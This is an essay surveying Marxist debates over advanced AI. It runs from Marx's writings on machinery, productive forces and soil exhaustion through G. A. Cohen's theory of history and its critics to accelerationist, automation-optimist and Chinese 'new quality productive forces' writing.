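# Productivist and Ecosocialist Marxism on Advanced AI

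## What Marx wrote about machines, growth and nature

Marxists disagree about whether to welcome advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One camp holds that history advances as humanity's power to produce grows, and it tends to see AI as a step towards abundance and shorter working hours. The other holds that technology built under capitalism harms the people who work with it and damages nature, and it wants to restrain AI or scale it down. Both camps draw on Karl Marx (1818–1883), often citing different passages.

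Productivism is the view that growth of the productive forces, meaning what a society produces with, is the main driver of history and a condition of socialism. Few people call themselves productivists, and mostly critics use the word. Ecosocialism is socialism that treats ecological limits as a constraint on what and how much people produce. Some ecosocialists support degrowth, a planned reduction of unnecessary production in rich countries. The Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito combines degrowth with common ownership and calls this degrowth communism. Other ecosocialists reject degrowth and want to change what a society produces without aiming to reduce the total.

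Many Marxists belong to neither camp. In *AI, Marxism & productive forces* (2023), an article on the socialist website Links, Michael Pröbsting borrows from Saito to criticize fellow Marxists who treat AI as a neutral technology. But he rejects Saito's politics and still maintains that the productive forces are the stronger driver of history "in the last instance".

Two further terms, from the debate about AI, have no counterpart in Marx. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions. Marx wrote about steam engines, power looms and self-acting mules (automatic spinning machines), so any claim a Marxist makes about AGI on his authority is an inference from those texts.

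### The 1859 Preface

The first camp relies most on a passage of about a page in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), where Marx summarised the "guiding principle" of his studies. The productive forces are a society's tools, machines, materials, technical knowledge and human labour power. The relations of production are the arrangements that determine who owns and controls those forces, and on what terms people work with them. In his account, these relations together form the economic structure on which law and politics rest.

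For a time the relations of production help the productive forces to grow. Later they hold that growth back, which Marxists call fettering. In Marx's words, "From forms of development of the productive forces these relations turn into their fetters." A period of social revolution follows. Marx's usual example was the craft guild, which had suited the small workshop but later obstructed larger-scale manufacture. He thought private property had likewise come to obstruct big industry.

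Marx wrote in the Preface that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that new relations cannot replace the old until the material conditions for them "have matured within the framework of the old society". Read literally, this means capitalism must develop the productive forces as far as it can before socialism can begin. The philosopher G. A. Cohen later built a full theory of history on such a reading. Pröbsting, by contrast, calls the Preface only "a rough and general outline". This is partly fair, since Marx does not say, for instance, whether fettered forces stop growing, grow more slowly than they could, or grow while people put them to bad use.

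In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx gave one exact mechanism by which low pay holds back automation. Suppose a machine takes 80 hours of labour to build and saves 100 hours of labour over its life (the numbers are illustrative). A society that counted labour would build it. An employer counts wages, and if the wages for those 100 hours buy goods that took only 50 hours to make, the machine costs more than the workers it would replace, so the employer keeps the workers. Marx therefore wrote in a footnote that a communist society would have "a very different scope for the employment of machinery". On this account, a change of ownership would speed up automation.

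### The Fragment on Machines

In 1857 and 1858 Marx filled a set of notebooks that editors published long after his death as the *Grundrisse* (German for "outlines"). About twenty pages of them now circulate separately as *The Fragment on Machines*. Marxists refer to this text more often than any of his others when they discuss automation. Its argument has three steps.

Marx's argument begins with the use of science in machinery. A craftsman's tool depends on the craftsman's skill, but a machine, Marx writes, itself "possesses skill and strength in place of the worker", who only watches it and guards against interruptions. The worker does not know the science that makes the machine run, and it acts on him "through the machine as an alien power". Society accumulated that knowledge, and the machine's owner uses it free of charge.

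Marx describes two ways this comes about. Sometimes invention becomes a business, and firms apply science directly to production. More often, he thought, employers divide a job into simpler and simpler motions until a mechanism can take the worker's place. He later called changes of this kind real subsumption, meaning that capital reshapes the work process itself rather than merely taking over work as it finds it. For example, a merchant who pays weavers for cloth from their own looms has only taken over their work, while a factory owner has reshaped it.

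In the second step, wealth comes to depend less on how many hours people work than on "the general state of science and on the progress of technology". The worker "steps to the side of the production process". Marx gives no figures in the notebooks, but a footnote in *Capital* indicates the scale. According to the factory inspector Alexander Redgrave, one spinner with three assistants minded at most 324 spindles in 1841. Thirty years later, a spinner with five assistants minded 2,200 and produced at least seven times as much yarn, which is nearly five times as much per person.

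Here Marx introduces the general intellect, his term for social knowledge that has become a productive force built into machines. He calls machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and says their spread shows how far such knowledge governs the conditions of social life. He wrote the phrase "general intellect" in English. Matteo Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, connects it with the "March of Intellect", a British campaign for mass education in the 1820s. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the Fragment, notes that the concept appears nowhere else in Marx's work. Much later writing about the knowledge economy nevertheless relies on it.

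In the third step, capital, meaning owners who must make a profit or go under, still measures wealth by labour time. Marx divides the working day into necessary labour, in which workers produce the equivalent of their wages, and surplus labour, which is the employer's profit. Suppose a twelve-hour day is split into six hours of each. If machinery halves the labour needed to produce what workers live on, the split becomes three and nine. The employer could then shorten the day by three hours and still get six hours of surplus labour, but has no reason to do so. So competition pushes firms to use less labour in production while their profits still depend on it. Marx calls capital "the moving contradiction" and concludes that "production based on exchange value breaks down".

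In the society that Marx thought should follow, workers would control their own surplus labour and measure wealth in "disposable time", the hours left over after necessary work, rather than in hours worked. He quotes with approval an anonymous pamphlet of 1821, according to which a nation is truly wealthy when people work six hours a day instead of twelve. Until then, he expected better machines to mean more work. In *Capital* he gives an example from the inventor Charles Babbage. Frames for making net improved so quickly that one bought for £1,200 might sell for £60 a few years later, so manufacturers hired double sets of workers and ran the frames 24 hours a day instead of eight.

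Both camps can find support in these pages. Marx says that capital "quite unintentionally" reduces human toil to a minimum, and that this reduction is the condition of labour's emancipation. He also says that machinery remains useful when it ceases to be capital, which sounds close to technological neutrality, the view that a technology can serve any social order equally well once its owners change. But he adds that the development of tools into machinery was no accident, and that it recast them in "a form adequate to capital". A machine can remain useful after a revolution and still suit the old owners better than the new ones, though Marx does not develop the point here.

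Some Marxists think the Fragment is a weak text. Spence calls its emphasis on machinery and other fixed capital "unduly narrow and productivist". Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, traces its conclusions to a one-sided idea of crisis that Marx had held since the early 1850s and to basic categories he had not yet worked out. Heinrich argues that *Capital* implicitly corrects the Fragment in its chapters on relative surplus value. Relative surplus value is the gain employers make when the necessary part of the working day shrinks, for example from six hours to three in a twelve-hour day. On this reading, falling labour time per product is an ordinary source of profit and need not lead to a breakdown.

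This is a serious objection to anyone who predicts the end of capitalism from the Fragment alone, since Marx never published the breakdown argument. But the gain requires workers whose necessary labour can shrink, so the objection would be much harder to sustain if a machine left almost nobody to employ.

### Productive forces as "destructive forces"

The second camp can also cite an early text. In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845–46 and later abandoned, Marx describes a stage at which the productive forces "only cause mischief, and are no longer productive but destructive forces (machinery and money)". Pröbsting quotes two similar passages from the manuscript. In one, the forces that grow up under private property get "a one-sided development only, and for the majority they become destructive forces".

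Pröbsting's modern examples are weapons, nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops and AI. He cites as a warning the 2023 statement in which leading AI experts listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is Pröbsting, not Marx, who extends the argument from machinery and money to AI. He doesn't explain how AI would cause an extinction and relies on the experts' word for that claim.

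In the manuscript, the destruction falls on people, not on soil or climate. Marx has in mind a class that bears all of society's burdens and enjoys none of its advantages, and whose labour "only sustains their life by stunting it". The harm arises "under the existing relationships". His remedy is for people to take over the productive forces, not to dismantle them, and he says they must now do this "merely to safeguard their very existence".

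Elsewhere in *The German Ideology*, Marx calls the development of the productive forces "an absolutely necessary practical premise" of communism, because without it "want is merely made general" and people go back to fighting over necessities. It is hard to derive either the productivist or the ecosocialist position from the manuscript without ignoring part of it.

In a line from the *Grundrisse* that Pröbsting also quotes, Marx writes that capital tends to raise the productive forces without limit and at the same time restricts "the main force of production, the human being himself". This complicates the idea of growth, because if human beings are the main productive force, a factory that doubles its output while wearing out its workers may not have increased the productive forces.

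### Soil and metabolism

Nature becomes a full part of Marx's argument in *Capital*. Saito, in *Marx's Ecological Notebooks* (2016), describes how in 1865–66 Marx studied the German chemist Justus von Liebig and the agricultural writer James F. W. Johnston, who both argued that farmers exhaust the soil if they neglect its natural laws. Crops take nutrients out of the ground. When the people who eat the food and wear the fibre live nearby, much of what the crops took returns to the fields as waste. Capitalism gathers people into large towns, which, Marx wrote, "prevents the return to the soil of its constituent elements".

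Marx called the exchange of materials between people and nature *Stoffwechsel*, or metabolism. John Bellamy Foster shows in *Marx's Ecology* that Marx used the term to define labour in general, as the process by which people regulate this exchange. Foster stresses Marx's remark that an "irreparable rift" had opened in it. Ecosocialists therefore call a break in the exchange a metabolic rift. The original example is nutrients that leave the soil and never return.

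In the sharpest passage, which Tanuro extracts in *Marx (and Engels) on nature*, Marx describes progress in capitalist farming as progress in the art "not only of robbing the labourer, but of robbing the soil". He argues that whatever raises fertility for a while also ruins its lasting sources, and that this happens fastest in countries whose development starts from modern industry, like the United States. In the Preface, the relations of production hold the productive forces back, whereas here they drive output up, and the rise in output damages what it depends on, "the soil and the labourer".

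Marx had been more optimistic in the Fragment, where he expected agriculture to become "the application of the science of material metabolism", regulated for the benefit of all, and mentioned no problems. In the soil passages of *Capital*, he blames the capitalist organisation of farming and towns but does not argue for producing less. In the same section, he looks forward to people deliberately restoring the exchange, as a rule that governs production. Saito finds the case for degrowth mainly in what Marx wrote and copied out after *Capital*.

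### The drafts to Vera Zasulich

The most important of these late texts is a set of drafts of Marx's reply to the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich. In February 1881 she asked him about the peasant commune, in which villagers held land jointly and periodically redivided it. Russian Marxists were telling her that, according to Marx's own doctrine, the commune had to perish so that capitalism could take its course, and she wanted to know whether he agreed.

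Marx wrote several drafts, most of them far longer than the reply he sent in March. In the reply, he limited the "historical inevitability" of the path described in *Capital* to Western Europe, and said that the commune could become the starting point of Russia's social regeneration if Russians first removed the pressures that were destroying it. In the drafts, he reasoned that because the commune existed at the same time as Western capitalism, Russians could adopt what capitalism had achieved without living through it. He also expected the crisis of capitalism in the West to end in a return to common property in a higher form.

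This conflicts with the Preface, at least if one reads the Preface as a timetable for every country. It is much less clear whether Marx had also given up on growing productive forces. The Russian route depended on machinery that capitalism had developed elsewhere, and he thought Russia's terrain was well suited to large-scale mechanised farming. In an 1882 preface to a Russian edition of the *Communist Manifesto*, he and Engels wrote that communal land could serve as the starting point for communism in Russia, provided that a revolution there set off a workers' revolution in the West and the two complemented each other.

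## The theory that growing productive forces drive history

Marx gave almost no argument for the theory of history in his 1859 Preface. G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), a Canadian philosopher who taught at Oxford, tried to supply one in *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978). By then, most Western Marxists had distanced themselves from the Preface, partly because of what Soviet leaders had done in the name of developing the productive forces. Cohen thought Marx meant what he wrote there and that it was defensible. His book is probably still the most careful case for what critics call productivism, although he later gave up the part that Marxists most need to justify welcoming AI.

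### Cohen's two theses

Left Voice, a socialist website that considers Cohen a fatalist, quotes the two central claims of his book. The development thesis is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. The primacy thesis is that their level of development explains what relations of production a society has. Cohen accepted that relations of production also influence the productive forces, but thought this influence was much weaker.

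Cohen derived the development thesis from three facts about people. They are rational enough to satisfy a strong want when they know how. They live in scarcity, so they can satisfy few wants without work. And they are intelligent enough to improve how they work. So occasionally somebody finds a better method, others copy it, and hardly anyone with an iron plough goes back to a wooden one. The thesis describes a tendency that strong enough obstacles can defeat, and Cohen argued that cases like the decline of the Roman Empire do not refute it.

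The primacy thesis needs more than this. Cohen argued that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society of computer technology, because people educated enough to run the computers would revolt and win. But by the same reasoning, as he pointed out, a slave society could not have computers. The constraint is symmetrical. What breaks the symmetry is the development thesis: the forces keep growing, so when forces and relations no longer fit together, it is the relations that give way. (The example assumes that advanced machines need educated workers. Cohen did not consider machines that could do without them, and for a society that had such machines his argument would not rule out slavery.)

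Capitalism speeds up technical progress, so Cohen also had to show how technology could explain capitalism. He used functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effects. *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980), in which the philosopher Andrew Levine and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright examine Cohen's book, illustrates the idea with an anthropologist's account of magic in the Trobriand Islands. In that account, rituals persist because they calm people before dangerous fishing trips. Cohen likewise held that a society has the relations of production it has because they suit the further growth of its productive forces, and therefore that capitalism exists because of its effect on technology.

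An explanation of this kind needs a mechanism that selects the useful arrangement, as natural selection does in biology. Cohen's mechanism was class struggle, in which a class attracts allies from the rest of society if production would thrive under its rule and loses them if it holds production back.

Cohen also matched types of society to the size of their surplus, which is what they produce beyond the producers' needs. Societies with no surplus have no classes. A small surplus goes with precapitalist class societies, a moderately high one with capitalism, and a massive one with a society in which the producers jointly control it. He thought the step from moderate to massive demanded so much deprivation and toil that workers would never freely choose it, and that only market competition could force it on them. He expected capitalism to return if revolutionaries acted too early. Jacobin's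 *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) follows him in treating the Soviet collapse as a "dramatic confirmation" of the theory. The collapse fits the theory, but it also fits explanations that have little to do with the level of technology, such as nationalism in the republics or the defects of central planning.

### Stalin's "sooner or later"

Pröbsting groups Cohen with Joseph Stalin, saying both treat the productive forces as neutral and always revolutionary. In *Dialectical and Historical Materialism*, long a standard text in Communist parties, Stalin (1938) wrote that change in production always begins with the productive forces, and first of all with tools. In his account, relations of production can speed up or slow down the development of these forces, but must "sooner or later" come into correspondence with them.

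Stalin's version has much in common with Cohen's. He sketches a similar motive when he writes that the people who first took up iron tools only wanted to lighten their labour. He also says that an old ruling class goes only when a new class removes it by force. But he argues that relations of production must catch up with the productive forces because otherwise there would be a "fundamental violation of the unity" of the two, which mostly restates the claim. Cohen offers reasons that a critic can check against history.

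Stalin and Cohen also differ on policy. Stalin told the party to base its programme primarily on "the laws of development of production", and declared that Soviet relations of production already corresponded fully to the productive forces. Cohen's theory implies otherwise, because a poor country that had abolished private ownership would have lacked the massive surplus that a classless society needs. Levine and Wright, who reject Cohen's conclusions, say that accepting the Preface does not commit anyone to Soviet policies such as the brutal collectivisation of farming.

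### From the theory to a welcome for AI

Cohen did not apply his theory to AI. A reader who wants to do so can argue as follows:

1. Productive power tends to grow, and relations of production eventually change to let it grow further.
2. Communism needs abundance, and abundance takes a massive surplus.
3. AI raises productive power.
4. More productive power brings abundance nearer.
5. Therefore AI brings communism nearer.
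6. Marxists should welcome whatever brings communism nearer, unless its costs are too high.
7. Therefore, unless its costs are too high, Marxists should welcome AI.

Cohen held the first two premises in 1978. The third is an added claim of fact. The fourth is also an addition, and another part of Cohen's book gives a reason to doubt it, even though it sounds like common sense. The sixth is a value judgement and not part of a theory of history, but Cohen, as a socialist, would presumably have accepted something like it.

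Premise 1 explains why societies change, but it doesn't imply that anyone should make them change faster. If the tendency is as strong as Cohen believed, productive power will grow without encouragement from Marxists. In *Equality*, one of his 1996 Gifford Lectures, he recalled that classical Marxists thought equality was inevitable but that its timing and the pain involved were not, and that they saw their task as making it come quickly and painlessly.

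Those two aims can conflict. Someone who wants to accelerate AI can say that each year of delay adds a year of avoidable toil, which is a real loss if the premises are true. Someone who wants to slow it down can say that a later transition would ruin fewer lives. The theory cannot settle this, because it doesn't specify how much suffering a faster transition would justify, and it assumes that people will be able to make good the losses later. It also describes a long-run tendency, so a society could refuse a particular machine without contradicting the theory.

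Even premise 3 is imprecise. G. A. Cohen later proposed that relations fetter the productive forces when output over time is lower than it would be under other relations, and he suggested that the standard of living might be a better measure of output than gross national product. In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Joshua Cohen asks whether more work for more pay counts as an improvement, and whether a higher average counts if the gap between people widens, and he finds no answer in the theory. If AI doubled output and left a third of the workforce without an income, a Marxist would have to answer such questions before saying that the productive forces had grown in the relevant sense.

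### Whether workers gain the power to act

Even if AI brought abundance within reach, communism would be no nearer unless some group could bring it about. Levine and Wright argue that this requirement is missing from Cohen's theory. They distinguish a class's interests from its capacities, which are the organisational, ideological and material resources it can use in a struggle. A class with every reason to change society may lack the resources to do it.

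In their medieval example, technology improved so slowly under feudalism that most peasants would probably have preferred to have neither progress nor lords, but they lacked the power to act on that preference. The lords pressed for more revenue and better weapons because they were competing with one another in war. So the scarcity the lords faced, and what was rational for them as a class, shaped production.

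Cohen's book already contained some replies. He thought that a class able to improve production gains allies, that the productive forces are stronger before each new crisis than before the last, and that a bad enough crisis makes the dangers of revolution tolerable by comparison. Levine and Wright answer that Cohen had abandoned the traditional theory on which crises must get worse, so he could not count on desperation to drive people to organise. They add that technology can weaken workers directly. Their examples, from 1980, were telecommunications that let firms spread production across the world, improved equipment for repression, and technical knowledge that managers keep to themselves.

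Cohen came to accept much of this. In the lecture on equality he listed four features that socialists once saw in the working class: its members were the majority, they produced society's wealth, they were exploited, and they were in need. The features never coincided perfectly, and he thought that by the 1990s no group in the rich countries had all four. He blamed this partly on "the increasing technological sophistication" of production, which had shrunk and divided the class that Marx expected it to enlarge. The political theorist David Miller, reviewing Cohen's 1995 book in the London Review of Books, writes that socialists can therefore no longer hope for a majority class with a compelling material interest in overthrowing capitalism.

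This weakens the inference about AI more than it weakens the same inference about earlier machines. A power loom still needed weavers, and weavers could strike. If AI did most of the work, the people without jobs might well be the majority and in need, but they would no longer be the producers, and withholding their labour would do the owners little harm. This extends Cohen's concession to a case he did not discuss. It suggests that the more completely step 3 comes true, the less anyone can rely on the old route from abundance to communism.

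### Brenner on property relations

The historian Robert Brenner challenged the idea that scarcity, rationality and intelligence are enough to make productive power grow. In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) and later essays, he argued that medieval peasants and lords both behaved sensibly and that farming stagnated as a result. Peasants who held land could feed themselves, so it was safer to grow a bit of everything than to specialise for a market that might fail. Lords could usually raise their incomes more reliably by taking more from the peasants or seizing more land than by investing in improvements.

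In Brenner's account, steady growth began in England because landlords had kept control of most of the land and leased it to tenants who had to compete for the leases. A tenant who did not cut costs lost his farm. French peasants held on to their plots much more successfully, and French farming did not develop in the same way. Since both countries had similar swings in population and trade, Brenner concluded that the outcome of conflict between lords and peasants caused the difference. If that is right, property relations explain whether the productive forces grow, which is nearly the reverse of the primacy thesis.

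A defender of Cohen can accept that English property relations caused the growth, because on the functional explanation, relations exist because they have such effects. But Brenner describes capitalist farming as an unintended by-product of conflicts in which nobody was aiming at growth, so the defender has to explain how those relations were selected. The best candidate is competition between societies, because countries with productive economies conquer the others or force them to adapt. The traditional Marxist account of China, which Levine and Wright use against Cohen, supports this answer. On that account, no class inside the country could have ended the stagnation, and the old order broke only when Western capitalism attacked it from outside.

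Historians still argue about Brenner's comparison. But if this is the best reply, it leaves only a weaker theory, in which the relations of production that generate more power tend to win. That theory could explain why governments feel compelled to develop AI when their rivals do, but it gives no reason to expect the winners to move towards abundance for everyone, let alone communism.

### The bias towards output

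An argument in the last main chapter of Cohen's 1978 book counts against premise 4. Bertram (2024) sets it out in *G.A. Cohen on the output bias*. If a new machine doubles what a worker produces in an hour, a factory can make as much as before in half the time, twice as much in the same time, or something in between. Cohen claimed that capitalism inherently favours the extra output. A firm that used the machine to reduce toil would lose sales and profit to its competitors and might eventually go bankrupt.

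Cohen argues that capitalism creates the means to free people from toil and then prevents people from using them. In his words, it "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". By abundance he meant enough goods, produced with as little unpleasant work as possible, not an endless flow of them. Levine and Wright observe that this changes what fettering means, because productive power keeps growing and the problem is how people use it.

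If the rich countries had already reached the threshold by 1978, a shortage of productive power was not what held them back, and a further increase from AI would not obviously help. On Cohen's argument, an AI system that lets an office do a week's work in a day would mostly lead to five times as much office work, or to fewer staff working the same hours. An optimist could reply that a large enough increase would make the waste harder to defend, so that people would finally demand shorter hours. This may be true, but it is a claim about politics, and the capacities objection applies to it.

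Bertram reports evidence against the strong form of the argument. According to the economists Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park, working hours since 1870 have fallen by about half in continental Europe and by about a third in English-speaking countries. In 1960 Germans worked 231 more hours a year than Americans, and by 1998 they worked 365 fewer, though both countries were capitalist throughout. Cohen had allowed that laws and unions could counteract the bias, since a rule that binds every firm puts none at a disadvantage, but he seems to have underestimated how much they could reduce it.

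Bertram also thinks that Cohen's explanation for the bias toward output over leisure was too narrow. States compete for wealth because it brings military and political power, so they favor output too, as the Soviet government did without private capitalists. Cohen traced the bias mainly to markets and thought that a market economy of worker-owned firms would share it. In 1978 he could point to comprehensive planning as the alternative. By the end of his life he conceded that a complex economy needs market signals, but as far as Bertram knows, he never reconsidered the output bias in that light. If both the early argument and the late concession are right, a socialist society with AI would still face some of the pressure to produce more instead of working less.

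### Cohen's retreat from abundance

Cohen's doubts about the theory grew. By the late 1990s, according to the *Radical Philosophy* article *Analytical Marxism*, he no longer thought it helped with the main problems facing socialists. He also gave up premise 2 in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), and he covered the same material in the Gifford lecture.

His reason was ecological. He wrote in the lecture that technical knowledge would go on growing, but that the earth's resources are "not lavish enough" for productive power, the capacity to turn nature into useful things, to grow at the same pace. He considered it certain that average Western consumption of fossil fuels and natural resources must fall drastically, and that the rest of the world, taken together, can never reach present Western levels of such consumption. He also believed, but only as a conjecture, that people could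 not obtain the same goods and services by new means.

Cohen came to see scarcity as a reason to demand equality, whereas Marx had seen it as the obstacle. Marx expected scarcity to restart the fight over necessities, so his hopes for society depended on his optimism about production. Cohen concluded that socialists had to give up both this optimism and Marx's pessimism about how people behave without plenty. While production is growing, the poor can become better off without ever catching up with the rich. Once average consumption has to fall, they can no longer do so, and large inequalities become harder to tolerate.

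Cohen's second objection does not depend on ecology. In *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, a chapter of the 1995 book, he argues that Marxists used super-abundance as a "technological fix" that spared them from asking what justice requires. If everyone can take whatever they need from a common store, nobody has to decide who deserves what. Cohen thought his fellow Marxists could no longer in good conscience avoid that question.

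Without premise 2, the inference to AI fails as it stands, because extra productive power no longer secures the condition communism was supposed to depend on. One of two ways to repair it is to dispute Cohen's conjecture and argue that AI will help people find new means of supplying the goods, such as cheap energy that does little damage. Cohen left room for this when he separated what was certain from what was not. The optimist would then have to show that such means are coming and that they save more resources than the AI uses.

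The second repair returns to Cohen's modest 1978 definition of abundance as enough goods for little toil. A society might achieve that with lower total consumption than rich countries have now, and AI could help by taking over unpleasant work. But the society would have to decide to take the gains as free time and share them, despite the pressures Cohen described in his chapter on output. Cohen wrote, "We cannot rely on technology to fix things for us", and under this repair AI is welcome only if a political argument about distribution is won first.

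## Marxists who welcome automation and AI

By the mid-1990s Cohen had stopped expecting technology to bring abundance. Other Marxists and socialists have since revived that hope, mostly without adopting his theory of history. The books from the 2010s are about automation in general, and much of the recent Chinese writing is about AI as it exists, while a few authors look forward to AGI. These writers also disagree about who would have the power to use better machines to build a better society, a question Levine and Wright put to Cohen.

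### Full automation as a demand

In 2013 two political theorists, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, published a short *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. Until then, people mostly associated accelerationism with the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s had looked forward to capitalism speeding up until it left humans behind. Williams and Srnicek argued that Land confused speed with acceleration, since capitalism moves fast but always in the same direction. They argued that it now produced patent disputes and slightly better gadgets instead of the great technical leaps people had expected in the mid-twentieth century.

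This is a version of Marx's claim about fettering in which the productive forces may keep growing but serve narrow ends. The manifesto proposes keeping the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and using them as a "springboard". Williams and Srnicek accepted that much of this infrastructure favours capitalist uses, so they did not treat technology as simply neutral, but they believed people could redesign it.

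Their book *Inventing the Future* (2015) turned the manifesto into four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) and a weaker work ethic. Full automation and a basic income are meant to reinforce each other. Low pay holds back automation, as Marx had argued in *Capital*. If everyone had enough to live on, fewer people would take dull or dangerous jobs at low pay, so employers would have to raise wages, which would make more machines worth buying. Shorter hours would share out the remaining work. Williams and Srnicek's argument does not depend on AGI, and they treated full automation as a goal that they did not expect any society to reach completely.

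The argument depends on first winning a generous basic income against the employers who would lose by it. Williams and Srnicek knew that the working class had fragmented, and they proposed a long campaign to change what people regard as common sense. Their model was the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of free-market thinkers founded in 1947, whose ideas governments took up some thirty years later. Their plan addresses how to gain the power to win the income, but it is slow. If AI replaced workers within a decade, they might lose the ability to strike well before they gained the income.

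In his later books, Srnicek is more cautious about what machines can achieve by themselves. *After Work* (2023), which he wrote with Helen Hester, looks at housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners spread through homes in rich countries, yet for about a century full-time housewives' working hours hardly fell, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. Cohen blamed competition between firms for the bias towards output, but these housewives were not working for competing firms. *Silicon Empires*, his book on AI, moves from the hours that machines could save to the struggle between companies and between states to control the technology.

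### Bastani and falling costs

The journalist Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British outlet Novara Media, goes further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He argues that information, energy and labour are all becoming so cheap that markets will struggle to price them. He says the same of minerals mined from asteroids, gene therapies and meat grown from cells.

Bastani's clearest case is information. The first copy of a song or a program may cost millions, but each further copy costs almost nothing. Firms that charged only the cost of a copy would go bankrupt, so they rely on copyright, patents or monopoly to keep prices up. Bastani thinks the cost of energy is also falling towards almost nothing. Sunlight is free, and the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the world's installed capacity doubled. Five more doublings at that rate would cut the price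 by about two thirds. In his account, machines that can see, move and learn would then make labour almost free too.

The three cases are less alike than this suggests. Solar power still costs money after its price falls by two thirds, and someone must provide the land, the grid and the panels. Current AI lies somewhere in between, because every answer from a large language model uses chips and electricity, though the cost of an answer has dropped quickly. Bastani could reply that he needs only a steep fall in costs, not free goods. But scarcity would then remain, and people would still have to decide who gets what, a question Cohen said Marxists had avoided.

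Bastani wants a left-wing party to win elections by promising a better life, and then to provide housing, transport, health care, education and information free to everyone. He prefers these services to a basic income, which he fears would leave people buying necessities from private firms. He also wants businesses to be owned by their workers, and local authorities to buy from them. He does not claim that cheap goods alone would bring communism. His book is about robots, driverless vehicles and machine learning, and came out before large language models reached the public.

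### Industry, planning and unions

Leigh Phillips, a science writer, and Matt Huber, a geographer at Syracuse University, defend large-scale industry as such. In an essay for the Guardian, Phillips complains that the left has lost its technological ambition. He argues in more detail in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), written with Michal Rozworski. Walmart plans what moves from supplier to warehouse to shop, on a scale comparable to a national economy, and its departments don't trade with one another. At Sears, the chairman Eddie Lampert instead made departments compete, and the company declined. Phillips and Rozworski conclude that computers and modern logistics make planning practical, and that what matters is whether the planning is democratic.

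Walmart, however, plans with prices that it takes from markets outside the company. A planned economy without such markets would have to get the information those prices provide in some other way, and Cohen came to doubt that it could. Better computers may weaken this objection but don't remove it, because part of the information is about what people want and what they would give up to get it, and people may not report this accurately.

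Phillips also has his own version of fettering, in which capitalism holds back some useful technologies because what is useful only partly overlaps with what is profitable. His example is new antibiotics. Doctors should use them sparingly and patients take them for a week or two, so drug companies earn more from medicines that people take for life. On this view, a publicly owned industry would develop some technologies faster than capitalism does. The same reasoning would support AI research into neglected diseases, but not AI that exists to sell advertising.

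In *Climate Change as Class War* (2022), Huber argues that a politics of consuming less appeals mainly to educated professionals and offers nothing to workers who already have too little. He wants governments to build clean power stations and transmission lines under public ownership, as the United States did with dams and power lines in the 1930s. He looks to unions in the electricity industry to force governments to do this, because their members know how the system runs and could shut it down.

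This answers Levine and Wright more definitely than the accelerationists did, because it names a group and explains its power. But it makes Huber's position on AI depend on where firms use it. His programme would benefit if AI helped engineers plan a grid, but he would lose the leverage he counts on if AI replaced the people who operate the grid. Huber doesn't state this in the book, but it follows from his premises.

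### DeepMind on the Communist Party's website

John Case, a former electronics worker, union organiser and software developer, welcomes AGI outright in *AI's potential to change society* (2026). The Communist Party USA published the article on its website with a note that his opinions are not necessarily the party's.

Case sees Google DeepMind's work as a big step towards AGI and compares the technology to the discovery of fire. He expects AGI-directed systems to take over manufacturing and farming, then most existing service jobs, pushing the cost of producing many necessities towards zero. Firms make no profit from abundant goods, so wage labour and trade would recede in one sector after another. This would create an "objective foundation" for a society that is "commodity free, and thus classless".

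Case's main evidence is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Case says it displays original and abstract reasoning that it learned in game-like environments, but he is confusing it with DeepMind's game programs, which learned by playing against themselves. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined, and it does one kind of task. It is a great scientific achievement but weak evidence about AGI, and general-purpose systems would have been a better example. Case's report that an AI assistant lets him program about three times as fast is more relevant.

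Case's inference from low costs to the end of profit is also doubtful. A company that controls the supply of a good can charge a high price for it even if it is cheap to make. Case partly admits this when he sets aside monopoly rents, and when he imagines a single property owner to whom everybody pays rent. He then argues that the foundations of capitalism disappear if costs approach zero, and that the conflict becomes more revolutionary if capitalism can't sustain the growth that AI requires. Since both outcomes lead to the end of capitalism, neither could count against his forecast.

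Case says the change requires the working class to remove monopoly capital, and he wants the United Nations to control AI. But he has also forecast that the industrial working class will disappear. He recounts how mass action by workers in the 1930s forced employers to accept unions, pensions and limits on the working day, but he doesn't explain what would give people the same power once employers no longer need them.

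### New quality productive forces

Much of the recent Marxist writing in favour of AI comes from China, the only leading AI power whose ruling party professes Marxism. Its central phrase is "new quality productive forces", which uses Marx's category of productive forces. Xi Jinping introduced the phrase in September 2023 and explained it to the Politburo, the party's leading body, in January 2024. He described advanced productive forces in which innovation plays the leading role, and which arise when workers, the means of labour, the objects of labour (what people work on) and the combination of all these improve together. The main sign of success is a large rise in total factor productivity, a measure from mainstream economics of the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Xi also says that these forces are green by nature.

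Chinese academics have written a body of work on "new quality productive forces". Zhao and Mi (2025), in *人类智能文明新形态*, an article on new forms of civilisation, describe productive forces as the fundamental driver of social development and AI as representative of the new ones. Their view is close to Soviet textbook doctrine. Zhang (2025), in *论人工智能时代新质生产力对当代资本主义生产关系的消解与重塑*, presents the new forces as an advance in Marxist theory and argues that they dissolve capitalist relations of production. But Zhang also says they contain a logic for guiding capital's "healthy and orderly development". The two claims are consistent only if private capital is to be used for now and abolished in the long run.

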